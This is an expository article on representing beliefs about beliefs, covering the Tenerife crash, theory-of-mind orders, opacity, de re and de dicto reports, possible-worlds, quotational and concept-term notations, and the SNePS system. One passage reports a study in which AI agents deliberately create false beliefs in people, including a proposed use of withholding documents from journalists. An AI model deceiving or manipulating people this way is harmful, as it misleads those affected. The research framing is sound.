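# Representing beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and whether they can be represented only in one's own concepts

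## What a belief about a belief is

A nested belief is a belief about a belief, such as George's belief that Mike believes that Mary is clever. People rely on nested beliefs whenever they lie, teach or bargain, and a computer system that deals with people or other systems needs some way to represent them too.

A belief of this kind contributed to the collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife on 27 March 1977. A KLM aircraft stood at the end of the runway, ready to go. A Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway, and low cloud hid both from the control tower. The KLM co-pilot read back the route the controller had given him and ended with the words "We are now at take-off". The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, recounts what followed. The controller had not given permission to take off, and he understood the sentence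 to mean that the aircraft was at its take-off position. He answered "Okay", then told the crew to stand by, but the aircraft was already rolling. When the KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am jet might not be clear of the runway, the captain answered emphatically that it was clear. About thirteen seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

The lowest level is a fact, that the Pan Am jet was on the runway. The next level is a belief about that fact, such as the KLM captain's mistaken belief that the runway was clear. The controller was right about the runway, since he asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left it, but he was wrong one level further up, about the KLM crew. If he took them to be standing in position, he presumably also took them to believe that they had to wait for his call. That last step is an inference from the record, but it mattered for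 safety, because a controller who had known that the captain thought the runway was clear and meant to go would hardly have answered "Okay".

Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation concluded in the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) that the fundamental cause of the crash was the KLM captain's decision to take off without clearance, and named "inadequate language" as a contributing factor. The Pan Am crew did not take the KLM co-pilot's words as a clear announcement of take-off either. They did consider that others might not know where they were, and radioed that they were still taxiing. Their message overlapped with the controller's, and a whistling noise partly obscured both messages in the KLM cockpit.

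### Counting the levels

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to understand that others have mental states, which may differ from one's own. They sort its uses by order. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, explain the orders with the example of David, who thinks about a newspaper.

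| What David thinks | Order |
|---|---|
| There is a newspaper on the table. | Zero |
| Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table. | First |
| Jack believes that Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table. | Second |

The table follows a recursive rule. In *Logic in the Lab*, Verbrugge (2013) explains that zero-order thinking concerns facts about the world, and thinking of order k+1 models someone's thinking of order k. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, "Bob knows that Alice knows that p" is written K<sub>Bob</sub>K<sub>Alice</sub>p. Verbrugge counts this as a second-order attribution because whoever writes the formula attributes to Bob knowledge about Alice's knowledge. Bob is at first order because he thinks only about Alice. Likewise, George is at first order when he thinks about Mike, and anyone who describes George's belief is at second order.

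Researchers number orders of belief differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) contrasts its own count with that of scholars who number the subject's own mental state zero. Other researchers number it one, so a "third-order" belief in one paper may be a "second-order" belief in another.

In *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation* (1986), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport uses an everyday case to answer the suspicion that a sentence like "John believes that Mary believes that Lucy is rich" must be a joke. Suppose I tell Mary, truthfully, that John thinks she doesn't like him. Then I believe that John believes that Mary believes that he is dislikable. The remark is easy to follow, even though it involves three nested beliefs, including my own.

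Questions about nested beliefs may be easy partly because they can require less reasoning than their wording suggests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the last move of the cake, and each knows that the others watched, the question is no harder than asking where the cake went, because that one event settles the answer. The paper therefore defines a question's "effective order" by splitting it into successively longer questions (where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on), finding the latest event that settles each answer, and counting the different events. In this example the effective order is one. If Amy alone then sees someone move the cake again, it rises to two, because the later move settles what Amy believes and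 the earlier one still settles what she thinks the others believe. The difference between nesting and effective order matters when interpreting test scores. The paper reports that in Hi-ToM, a collection of test questions for language models, only 3 of the 120 questions with four nested beliefs had an effective order of four.

A belief about a belief can also be true or false regardless of whether the belief it is about is true. A bystander at Tenerife who knew that the KLM captain thought the runway was clear would have held a true belief about a false one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the goal of producing all four combinations of true and false beliefs at these two levels, as well as true and false beliefs that were not about other beliefs. The systems had to do this by moving objects and directing people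 in and out of rooms, not by persuading anyone through conversation. The paper describes a possible business use, in which a software agent keeps journalists from learning of an unannounced product by choosing which documents to release. The agent has to work out what the journalists will conclude from what they see. Forty years earlier, Rapaport had made the general point that a system whose plans must allow for other agents' plans has to reason about beliefs about beliefs, because the other agents are doing the same.

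### Attitudes, contents and concepts

A belief is a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition. Hoping that it is raining and doubting that it is raining are also propositional attitudes. The proposition is the content of the attitude, and one person may believe the same proposition that another doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides the attitudes into the belief-like, which ought to fit the world, and the desire-like, which are satisfied only if the world fits them. We use both kinds to predict what people will do. If you believe that Jay wants to avoid a certain guest and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, you will expect him to stay at home. Someone who knows that you believe all this can predict that you will expect him to stay at home.

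The content of a belief does not depend on the language used to express it. Galileo could have expressed his belief that the earth moves with the words "La terra si muove", and an English speaker who agrees with him believes the same proposition. Concepts are harder to attribute. A concept is a component of thought by which an agent thinks of a thing, property or relation, and an agent may have two concepts of one thing without realizing that they are of the same thing. Philosophers in the tradition of Gottlob Frege use the term "modes of presentation" for the ways in which a thing is presented to a thinker.

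The believer is the agent whose belief is in question, and the representer is the person or system that represents that belief. At Tenerife, the controller was a representer and the KLM captain was a believer, though the captain could just as well have represented the controller's beliefs.

### Opacity

Venus is called the Morning Star when it appears before sunrise and the Evening Star when it appears after sunset. Rapaport describes someone, A, who believes that the Evening Star is a planet but denies that the Morning Star is one. A is wrong about the astronomy, but can hold both beliefs until learning that the two names refer to the same body.

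This upsets an inference that is otherwise safe. If the Evening Star is a planet, and the Evening Star is the Morning Star, then the Morning Star is a planet. The inference fails if we put "A believes that" in front of the first sentence and the conclusion. A believes that the Evening Star is a planet, and the Evening Star is the Morning Star, but A does not believe that the Morning Star is a planet. Belief reports are therefore called opaque, which means that swapping one expression for another with the same reference can change whether the report is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces the difficulty to an essay that Frege published in 1892, and its place in modern discussion to W. V. Quine in the 1950s and 1960s.

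The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out an argument that can be used against saying that A believes, without realising it, that the Morning Star is a planet. The argument is about Lois Lane's beliefs on Superman and Clark Kent, but it also applies to the two stars. It starts from the plausible principle that someone who sincerely accepts a sentence, on reflection and with a proper grasp of it, believes what the sentence expresses. A accepts "The Evening Star is a planet" and "The Morning Star is not a planet". If the names were interchangeable inside belief reports, A would believe both that the Morning Star is a planet and that it is not. A would then have contradictory beliefs, when all A lacks is a piece of information. Some philosophers, the "naive Russellians", still hold that proper names are interchangeable in belief reports, and explain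 the apparent difference between the reports in another way. The dispute is about what makes reports true and doesn't change how A behaves. Anyone who wants to predict which of the two A will call a planet still has to distinguish A's two ways of thinking.

Rapaport concluded that a reasoning system that represents A's beliefs must be able to handle both items in A's "data base", one for each star, even if its own data include the fact that there is only one planet. He also warned that if A believes p, and p is logically equivalent to q, the system should not infer without further information that A believes q.

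### De re and de dicto

Opacity lets a reporter choose whose description of things to use in a report. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe illustrate this in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (1997) with the sentence "Columbus believed that Castro's island was India."

Suppose someone asks which body of land Columbus took to be India, and the speaker has for the moment forgotten the name "Cuba". The sentence is then a true answer. "Castro's island" is the speaker's way of picking out the land, and the listener has no reason to think that it was Columbus's. This is a de re report, a report "of the thing". Suppose instead that the question was what went through Columbus's mind when he sighted land. Now the same sentence is false. Columbus had never heard of Castro, and would hardly have called the land an island if he thought it was India. Read this way the report is de dicto, "of what is said":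 it purports to give the believer's own way of thinking. A better de dicto report would be that Columbus believed that the body of land he saw before him was India. (Columbus would have thought "that I see before me", and beliefs about oneself bring a difficulty of their own.)

Rapaport and colleagues give each reading its own wording. "Columbus believed *of* Castro's island that it was India" is de re, and the speaker may replace "Castro's island" with any expression that he or she thinks refers to the same place. "Columbus believed *that* Castro's island was India" is de dicto, and allows no such replacement. A listener can tell from the de re report which island Columbus's belief was about, but not how he thought of it.

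Quine found the same ambiguity in "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* writes out in two ways:

- Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has two readings. On the first reading, Ralph simply believes that there are spies, as most people do. On the second, Ralph suspects a particular person of being a spy.

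Ordinary English does not always follow the fixed wordings. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", the word "I" is inside the that-clause but does not show how Alice thinks of him. A listener has to work out which parts of a report come from the believer and which from the reporter. The believer's part matters most for explaining action. Columbus, for example, acted as if he had reached India, and no fact about Castro helps explain what he did.

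### The false-belief task

Psychologists needed a test of whether someone represents another person's belief or simply reports the facts. Asking about true beliefs doesn't distinguish the two, because a child who considers only where an object is will also say correctly where a well-informed person thinks it is. The false-belief task instead asks what another person believes or will do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts.

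Leslie (2000) describes the best-known version, with two characters called Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box. The experimenter then asks a child who has followed the scene to say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. To answer correctly, the child, who knows the marble is in the box, must take into account that Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket.

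A second-order version adds a second person's belief about the first person's belief. In the example that Arslan and colleagues use, John has put some chocolate in a drawer, and Mary moves it to a toy box. John sees her move it, but Mary does not notice that he has seen. Children are asked where Mary thinks John will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the drawer, but a child who considers only John's belief will say the toy box, because John knows the chocolate is there.

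### How such beliefs are stored, and in whose concepts

Anyone following the scene with Sally's marble has to store "the marble is in the box" as fact and "the marble is in the basket" as Sally's belief, and keep the two separate. Representing Mary's belief about what John believes requires a separate place for John's beliefs within the one for Mary's. In AI research, a belief space is the part of a system's memory that holds the beliefs it attributes to a given agent.

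A second problem arises when the representer and the believer apply different concepts to the same thing. The false-belief task hardly tests this, because the child and Sally think of marbles and baskets in much the same way and differ only over a location. Columbus and his modern reporter differ in their concepts too. The co-pilot and the controller at Tenerife differed in a smaller way. The co-pilot used "at take-off" to describe an action, and the controller, who had both concepts, wrongly took it to describe a position. When the representer lacks the believer's concepts, it is unclear what should go into the belief space. Rapaport noted in 1986 that a system's belief space for another agent contains the system's representations of that agent's representations, not the agent's own. The more general own-concepts claim is that any representation of another's belief is built from the representer's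 own concepts.

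## Three ways to write down a belief about a belief

Logicians and AI researchers use three main notations for sentences like "George believes that Mike believes that Mary is clever." Depending on the notation, the part after "believes that" is a formula, the name of a sentence, or a term for a concept. The choice affects which beliefs a system can express and which conclusions it will draw from them.

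### Belief as an operator

Barnden (1986), in *Imputations and Explications*, gives the sentence this form in modal logic:

`B(george, B(mike, clever(mary)))`

The formula `clever(mary)` is true if Mary is clever, and `B(mike, clever(mary))` is true if Mike believes that she is. The second expression is also a formula, so George's belief about Mike's belief can be written as `B(george, B(mike, clever(mary)))`, and the nesting can continue without limit. `B` is a modal operator, so it combines with a whole formula, as "not" does, and does not stand for a relation between Mike and some object.

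The usual account of when such a formula is true comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who explained belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, describes a version that the AI researcher Robert Moore worked out for knowledge, and extends it to belief. A person's beliefs rule out some worlds, and Haas calls the remaining ones the person's alternatives. Someone who knew everything would have a single alternative, the actual world, and someone who knew nothing would have every world as an alternative. A person believes P if P is true in all of their alternatives.

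What Mike believes can differ between worlds, so a model of nested beliefs also has to list Mike's alternatives separately for each world. Logicians call this link between worlds and alternatives Mike's accessibility relation.

Suppose Mary is not clever and Mike knows it, but he has politely praised her in front of George. George thinks the praise was sincere but has no opinion of his own about Mary. Three worlds are enough to model this.

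| World | Is Mary clever? | George's alternatives | Mike's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (the actual world) | No | w1, w2 | w0 |
| w1 | Yes | w1, w2 | w1 |
| w2 | No | w1, w2 | w1 |

To find out whether `B(george, B(mike, clever(mary)))` is true at w0, we work from the outside in:

1. George's alternatives at w0 are w1 and w2. The whole formula is therefore true at w0 if `B(mike, clever(mary))` is true at both w1 and w2.
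2. At w1, Mike's only alternative is w1, and Mary is clever there. So `B(mike, clever(mary))` is true at w1.
3. At w2, Mike's only alternative is again w1. So `B(mike, clever(mary))` is true at w2 as well, although Mary is not clever at w2.
4. The inner formula is true at both of George's alternatives, so the whole formula is true at w0.

The table also shows that George has no opinion on whether Mary is clever, because his alternatives are w1, where she is clever, and w2, where she is not. If w1 were his only alternative, he would share the belief that he attributes to Mike. He is wrong about Mike, whose only alternative at w0 is w0 itself, where Mary is not clever. Exchanging the two men's names gives `B(mike, B(george, clever(mary)))`, which, unlike the original formula, is false at w0 because Mike knows that George has no opinion.

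### Logical omniscience

The possible-worlds reading has a serious fault. It implies that George believes everything that follows from his beliefs, a property logicians call logical omniscience. Suppose George believes P, and P entails Q. Then P is true in all of his alternatives, and Q is true in every world where P is true, so Q is also true in all of his alternatives. George therefore believes Q, however long the proof from P to Q is.

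Haas illustrates the fault with a mathematics class. The students believe the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory, which entails that every set can be well-ordered (arranged so that each non-empty subset has a first member). A teacher who used this model to reason about the students would conclude that they believed this theorem as soon as they knew the axioms, and would see no need to teach it.

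The same reasoning also has the odd result that George believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. If two of his beliefs contradict each other, even in a way that would take a mathematician years to discover, there is no world where both are true. George then has no alternatives, so every formula is trivially true in all of them and he believes everything.

Nesting makes the problem worse, because Mike is logically omniscient in every world of the model, including all of George's alternatives. If George believes that Mike believes the axioms, George must also believe that Mike believes every theorem. The model therefore cannot represent George as thinking that Mike has missed a consequence of his own beliefs. Teachers often think this about their students, and chess players who set traps think it about their opponents.

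Haas raises a related complaint about introspection. In the model above, George has the same alternatives in all three worlds, so whatever he believes, he also believes that he believes it, believes that he believes that he believes it, and so on. A modeller can avoid this result by choosing a different accessibility relation for George. But no choice of relation removes logical omniscience, because its derivation doesn't depend on which worlds are George's alternatives.

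Haas argues that the theory describes beliefs but leaves out the reasoning that produces them, and so treats all reasoning as if it took no time. A planning program that used such a theory would have no reason to set aside time to work something out. The problem comes from Hintikka's reading of `B`, not from the notation. Logicians have proposed other readings, including logics of awareness, which restrict a person's beliefs to matters the person is aware of.

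### Belief as a relation to a sentence

Haas instead based a theory of belief on what programmers do. To give a program the belief that snow is white, a programmer writes an expression such as `white(snow)` and adds it to the expressions that represent the program's beliefs. In Haas's theory, to believe something is to have a sentence stored. Kurt Konolige and Donald Perlis, also AI researchers, proposed theories of the same kind.

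`B` then becomes an ordinary relation between an agent and a sentence, and its second place takes the name of a sentence. The simplest way to name a sentence is to put quotation marks around it. In this notation, as Barnden writes it, George's belief becomes:

`B(george, 'B(mike, 'clever(mary)')')`

The inner quotation marks enclose the sentence that Mike supposedly has stored. The outer ones enclose the sentence that George has stored, which contains a quotation.

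If beliefs are sentences, they must be in some language. Haas recognises that "men, machines and Martians" might use very different languages for the same belief, but he sets this possibility aside. The robot in his theory assumes that everyone else represents beliefs exactly as it does, so `'clever(mary)'` is a sentence of the robot's own language, used in place of however Mike represents the belief.

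Plain quotation cannot express "John knows what Mary's phone number is". An obvious attempt, with `K` for "knows", is:

`∃n K(john, 'phone(mary) = n')`

It fails because `n` inside the quotation marks is only a letter. The quantifier `∃n` ("there is an n such that") has no effect on it, just as a fact about cats has no effect on the claim that "cat" has three letters. Haas's remedy is to quote each symbol separately and leave `n` unquoted:

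`∃n (K(john, '=('phone('mary), n)) ∧ arabic(n))`

The quoted symbols now stand for operations that build a sentence from its parts. If `n` is the numeral "5766", the result is the sentence `phone(mary) = 5766`. The formula is true if John knows some sentence of this form whose right-hand side is an Arabic numeral.

Haas requires an Arabic numeral because telephones have Arabic numerals on their buttons. If they had Roman numerals, callers would need those instead. John may know that Mary's number is the same as Bill's, but he can't dial it from that description alone.

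### The cost of self-reference

Once a language has names for its own sentences, a sentence can be about itself. Let `b` be the name of the sentence "George does not believe b":

`b = '¬B(george, b)'`

Suppose George has perfect insight into his own mind. Whenever he believes a sentence, he believes that he does, and whenever he doesn't believe one, he believes that he doesn't. If he does not believe `b`, he believes that he does not believe `b`. But that is `b` itself, so he must believe `b`. He then also believes that he believes `b`, which contradicts `b`, so George cannot have both perfect insight and consistent beliefs.

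In the three-world model George had perfect insight without any contradiction. The operator notation has no names for formulas, so it cannot express `b`.

*Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes* (Morreau and Kraus, 1998) says that theories that treat beliefs as relations to sentences attract AI researchers, but that general results proved by the logicians Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason seem to show that such theories are not viable if the language is expressive enough.

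One way out is to forbid self-reference. Konolige used a hierarchy of languages, each of which could describe only the sentences of languages below it. Haas objected that this also rules out harmless beliefs. A man might notice that he never forgets anything that interests him strongly. If this observation interests him strongly, it applies to itself and is probably true of itself. Haas therefore kept a single language. He also treated introspection as something people do on purpose, and only as far as the problem requires. People who introspect this way lack the perfect insight that the argument about `b` depends on.

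Haas still had to deal with truth. A program should be able to conclude that gold is an element from two premises, that John believes gold is an element and that everything John believes is true. In the quotational notation the premises are:

- `B(john, 'element(gold)')`
- `∀x (B(john, x) → true(x))`

These imply `true('element(gold)')`. To infer `element(gold)` from this, the program needs the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes, or `true('P') ↔ P`. This principle leads to the liar paradox. If `p` is the name of the sentence `¬true(p)`, the principle gives `true(p) ↔ ¬true(p)`.

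Haas answers with the idea of a grounded sentence, one whose truth value we can work out without circular reasoning. He proves that the principle can hold for every grounded sentence. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, he notes that an ordinary remark can turn out to be ungrounded. For example, Joe Smith sees a road sign too far away to read and remarks that the statement on it is true. When he gets closer, he reads on the sign that his remark is false.

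Haas argues that such accidents are rare enough for a robot to use the principle safely, and that ordinary people also rely on it without being able to solve the paradox. This argument is reasonable for everyday purposes, but weaker if someone can put up such a sign deliberately.

### Terms that stand for concepts

In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, McCarthy (1979) kept ordinary logic and added concepts to the things its terms can stand for. He used neither operators nor quotation marks.

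The idea goes back to Frege, who distinguished what a phrase refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. In "Pat dialled Mike's telephone number", the phrase "Mike's telephone number" refers to a number. On Frege's account, the same phrase in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" refers to its usual sense, which McCarthy calls the concept of the number. If Mary and Mike share a telephone, then Pat also dialled Mary's number, but it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's number.

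McCarthy uses separate terms for a thing and a concept of it, where English uses one phrase for both. `mike` stands for the man and `Mike` for a concept of him. `telephone mike` stands for his telephone number and `Telephone Mike` for the concept of that number. The function `denot` maps a concept to the thing it is a concept of, so `denot Mike = mike`. McCarthy does not settle what a concept is, and acknowledges that readers who are uneasy about the word will remain so.

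Other functions lead back from things to concepts, and the two kinds together can untangle a remark that McCarthy credits to Bertrand Russell, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is." Nobody who makes this remark is confessing to a belief that the yacht was longer than itself. McCarthy's formula is:

`true Believed(I, Greater(Length Youryacht, Concept1 denot Length Youryacht))`

`Length Youryacht` is the concept of the yacht's length. `denot` maps this concept to the actual length, perhaps 12 metres, and `Concept1` maps that length to a standard concept of 12 metres. The speaker therefore believed the yacht was longer than 12 metres, which was false but not absurd. McCarthy conceded that the formula looks problematical, but thought it would probably be useful if it was consistent.

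McCarthy capitalised terms only once, however deep the nesting. On his pattern, George's belief would be `true Believe(George, Believe(Mike, Clever Mary))`, where everything after `true` stands for a proposition and `true` asserts it. He expected that concepts of concepts would eventually be necessary, and Lewis Creary built a scheme with them in the same year. Barnden (1986), in *A Viewpoint Distinction in the Representation of Propositional Attitudes*, explains it with examples about Jim's wife. With Mary in her place, Mike's belief is:

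`believe(mike, Clever(Mary))`

This relates Mike himself to the proposition that Mary is clever, and a concept of Mary is part of that proposition. George's belief about Mike's belief is:

`believe(george, Believe(Mike, Clever$(Mary$)))`

Each "believes that" raises everything after it by one level. Mary's name comes after two, so the formula needs a concept of a concept of her. Mike's name comes after only one, so it would need a dollar sign only if the sentence described someone's belief about George's belief.

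| Term | What it stands for | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| `mike` | Mike himself | Mike believes something. |
| `Mike` | A concept of Mike | George believes that Mike believes something. |
| `Mike$` | A concept of that concept | Lucy believes that George believes that Mike believes something. |

"Lucy believes that George believes that Mike believes that Mary is clever" is written as `believe(lucy, Believe(George, Believe$(Mike$, Clever$$(Mary$$))))`. The levels can continue without limit. In Frege's terms, a word refers to its usual sense inside one belief report, to a sense of that sense inside a doubly nested report, and so on.

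It may seem that `Mary` would do where Creary has `Mary$`. But what Mike believes is a proposition, and George can think of that proposition in more than one way. He may know that it is the proposition that Mary is clever, or he may know it only as whatever Bill said yesterday. In the second case a formula in Creary's style would be:

`believe(george, Believe(Mike, Said-yesterday(Bill)))`

`Clever$(Mary$)` and `Said-yesterday(Bill)` are different concepts of the same proposition. If the formula contained the proposition itself instead of one of these concepts, it would not show whether George knew what Mike's opinion was. People are often in George's position, as when a patient believes that her doctor believes what the specialist wrote, but hasn't read the letter herself.

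The scheme also has drawbacks. Barnden found Creary not entirely clear about what a concept of a concept is. Creary needs special operators beyond ordinary logic to write "there is" inside a belief, and his paper gives no rules of inference for them. Barnden's main complaint, which he also makes about quotation, is that the formulas attribute to George notions that only a theorist would have.

### How the three compare

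| | Operator with possible worlds | Quotation | Terms for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Only for expressions that can pick out different things in different worlds | For any two different expressions | For any two different concepts |
| "Mike believes everything Bill believes" | No single formula in ordinary modal logic | `∀x (B(bill, x) → B(mike, x))` | `∀P (believe(bill, P) → believe(mike, P))` |
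| Logical omniscience | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Depends on which propositions count as the same |

**Opacity.** Suppose George believes that Mike believes that Mary is clever, and Mary is Jim's wife. It should not follow that George believes that Mike believes that Jim's wife is clever, because George may never have heard of the marriage, or may think that Mike hasn't. Possible worlds handle this well because "Jim's wife" can refer to different women in different worlds, and Jim may be married to somebody else in the worlds that matter for George's belief about Mike.

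Possible-worlds models handle expressions that pick out the same thing in every world badly. Haas observes that someone who knows only that Mary's phone number equals six times thirty-one squared would not normally be said to know her number. But six times thirty-one squared is 5766 in every world, so in the model anyone who believes that her number is six times thirty-one squared also believes that it is 5766. This is another case of logical omniscience, in which the model fails to treat belief contexts as opaque.

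Quotation distinguishes the two because `'phone(mary) = 6 × 31²'` and `'phone(mary) = 5766'` are names of different sentences. McCarthy distinguishes them by treating them as different concepts. He treats an example of Quine's in the same way. Ralph sees a man called Ortcutt skulking about and concludes that he is a spy, then sees him on the beach without recognising him. Ralph has two concepts, `P1` and `P2`, and `denot` maps both to Ortcutt. Ralph believes both `Isspy P1` and `Not Isspy P2`.

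Quotation can also make distinctions that are too fine. `'clever(mary) ∧ rich(mary)'` and `'rich(mary) ∧ clever(mary)'` are different sentences, though hardly anyone would believe one and not the other. A system that uses quotation needs a rule to infer the second from the first.

**Quantification.** The natural way to write "Mike believes everything Bill believes" is `∀p (B(bill, p) → B(mike, p))`. This isn't a formula of ordinary modal logic, because `B` must combine with a formula and a variable such as `p` stands for a thing. A modeller can represent the situation by making each of Mike's alternatives one of Bill's, so that whatever is true in all of Bill's is also true in all of Mike's, or by writing a separate formula, `B(bill, P) → B(mike, P)`, for every P. But an endless list of formulas has no single negation, so a system that relied on it could not express that Bill believes something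 Mike doesn't.

Quotation and concept terms have no such difficulty, because their variables can stand for sentences and propositions. But they carry a risk of paradox. McCarthy warned that plausible axioms about knowledge might bring Montague's paradoxes into his own scheme, and he expected to need somewhat unintuitive restrictions.

The operator notation is more successful with "someone". "George believes that Mike believes that someone is clever" has three readings, one more than Quine's sentence about Ralph and the spy, and the position of the quantifier again distinguishes them:

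- `∃x B(george, B(mike, clever(x)))`: there is a particular person whom George believes Mike believes to be clever.
- `B(george, ∃x B(mike, clever(x)))`: George believes that Mike has a particular person in mind, but George may not know who it is.
- `B(george, B(mike, ∃x clever(x)))`: George believes that Mike believes that there are clever people.

Barnden found a case that fits neither reading. Mike believes that the house at 600 Park Street is red, but there is no house at that address. "Mike believes that some house is red" is true of him because he has a specific house in mind. The usual formula for a specific house, `∃h B(mike, house(h) ∧ red(h))`, requires the house to exist. The alternative, `B(mike, ∃h (house(h) ∧ red(h)))`, omits that he is thinking of a specific one.

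A different kind of quantifier, which ranges over expressions, solves this problem but fails on "Mike believes that some house of which he has a hazy idea is red". "Hazy" describes Mike's idea rather than the house, so the formula has to mention the idea. Terms for concepts make this possible: `∃P (hazy(P) ∧ believe(mike, House(P) And Red(P)))`.

**Logical omniscience.** In Haas's theory, a robot does not automatically believe everything that follows from its stored sentences. It believes a sentence only if it can retrieve it quickly, so a conclusion that would take ten minutes to work out is not a belief. The theorist then has to specify which conclusions people do draw. Konolige did this by modelling an agent's reasoning as an inference procedure, while Haas took the agent's goals into account. If John knows that Mary's number is 5766 and that Bill's number is the same, he will infer that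 Bill's number is 5766 when he is trying to work it out, but he may never do so if he has no interest in it.

With concept terms, which beliefs an agent counts as having depends partly on when two propositions are the same. McCarthy asks whether `Not Not Q` is the same proposition as `Q`, or a different one that is true in the same circumstances. If they are the same, anyone who believes `Q` believes `Not Not Q` without having to infer it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had treated all logically equivalent expressions as having the same concept, which works well for reasoning about what is necessary. McCarthy notes that if this were applied to knowledge, everyone would have known Fermat's last theorem, provided it was true, even though no one had proved it by 1979. Carnap avoided this result by using a stricter test of sameness for knowledge. McCarthy doubted that either everyday usage or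 usefulness in AI would clearly favour one standard, and wanted researchers to study both.

McCarthy also suggested that concepts might be expressions of an abstract language in which the written form of the symbols does not matter. Concept terms would then be close to quotation, except that a theorist could count "X equals Y" and "Y equals X" as the same expression.

Notations can also differ less than they appear to. *Propositions and Attitudes* (Zimmermann, 2025) discusses a theorem by the philosopher David Kaplan, which shows that a coding procedure can reproduce Frege's analysis within a rival framework descended from Russell's. Comparing what the notations can express may therefore not be enough to choose between the two approaches. Zimmermann argues that Frege's could still be preferable because it is simpler or closer to how people think, and that choosing between them requires more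 evidence about language.

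## How the SNePS system stores other agents' beliefs

In McCarthy's notation, some terms stand for things and others for concepts of things. A group at the State University of New York at Buffalo instead built SNePS, a computer system in which every term stands for an object of thought. Maida and Shapiro (1982) argued for this approach in *Intensional concepts in propositional semantic networks*, and Rapaport, who belonged to the same group, criticized McCarthy for mixing the two kinds of term.

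The group uses SNePS, the Semantic Network Processing System, to model the mind of a single agent, Cassie, whom they refer to as "she". A user types English sentences, and Cassie adds their content to her network and answers questions in English.

### Nodes for objects of thought

A semantic network consists of nodes and the labelled arrows, or arcs, that connect them. In SNePS a node can stand for an individual, a property or a whole proposition. Because a proposition has its own node, another proposition can be about it, so one belief can be about another. The arcs only show how the parts of a proposition fit together and don't stand for concepts.

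Shapiro and Rapaport (1986), in *SNePS Considered as a Fully Intensional Propositional Semantic Network*, give two reasons why the nodes should stand for objects of thought. First, a mind can have two objects of thought where the world has one thing, as with the Morning Star and the Evening Star. Second, people think and talk about things that don't exist, such as Santa Claus or a golden mountain, and even impossible things, such as a round square. The group based its account on the work of the philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that every act of thinking or believing has an object, whether or not that object exists.

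Nodes correspond one to one with concepts, or objects of thought, which the group calls the Uniqueness Principle. If Cassie doesn't recognise the Morning Star and the Evening Star as the same thing, she builds a node for each. When she learns that they are the same planet, she keeps both nodes and adds a proposition that they correspond to the same actual object.

In another case from Rapaport and colleagues, someone tells Cassie that the author of *Waverley* is in the next room. If she knows that Scott wrote *Waverley*, she uses her existing node for Scott. Otherwise she builds a new one. The number of nodes therefore depends on what Cassie recognises, so no one could tell from her network alone how many things there really are.

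### Building "Oscar believes that Lucy is sweet"

Oscar is a second agent with his own network. When he tells Cassie "Lucy is sweet", he has a node for Lucy and two beliefs about her, that her name is "Lucy" and that she is sweet. Cassie has no access to his nodes, so she builds the nodes below from his words alone. Labels that begin with B are for individuals, and labels that begin with M are for propositions.

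| Node | What it stands for | Does Cassie believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| B8 | Oscar | (not a proposition) |
| M45! | B8's name is "Oscar" | Yes |
| B9 | The person Oscar is talking about | (not a proposition) |
| M49 | B9's name is "Lucy" | No |
| M51 | B9 is sweet | No |
| M52! | B8 believes M49 | Yes |
| M53! | B8 believes M51 | Yes |

M51 has two arcs, an "object" arc to B9 and a "property" arc to a node for sweetness, which another arc connects to the English word "sweet". M53 has three arcs, an "agent" arc to B8, an "act" arc to a node for believing, and an "object" arc to M51. Oscar's node, B8, is thus both the subject of M45 and the believing agent in M53. Shapiro and Rapaport's *Models and minds* (1991) states the general requirement that a system must represent other agents both as objects of belief and as agents who believe.

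The exclamation mark shows that a node is asserted, which means that Cassie herself believes it. M51 has to be in her network because M53 is about it, but M51 has no mark, so its presence doesn't mean that she believes it. In *SL*, a paper on a logic for Cassie's beliefs, Chalupsky and Shapiro (1994) compare her mind to a container in which only some of the propositions are flagged as beliefs. The others may be parts of larger propositions, or left over from questions she has considered.

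If Cassie comes to agree with Oscar about Lucy, she asserts M51 rather than creating another proposition. M51 becomes M51!, and M53! still points to it. She could then correctly say that she believes the same thing as Oscar, because the node that is the object of his belief is also asserted as hers. If she disagreed, she could assert the negation of M51 and leave M53! unchanged.

Shapiro and Rapaport's 1986 paper includes a conversation in which this separation affects Cassie's answers. Cassie had already learned that a young girl called Lucy was sweet. The user then told her that John believed that Lucy was rich, and asked "Who is rich". Cassie answered "I don't know" because she had no asserted node representing that anyone was rich. She did not answer "no one" because the program doesn't treat missing information as evidence that something is false.

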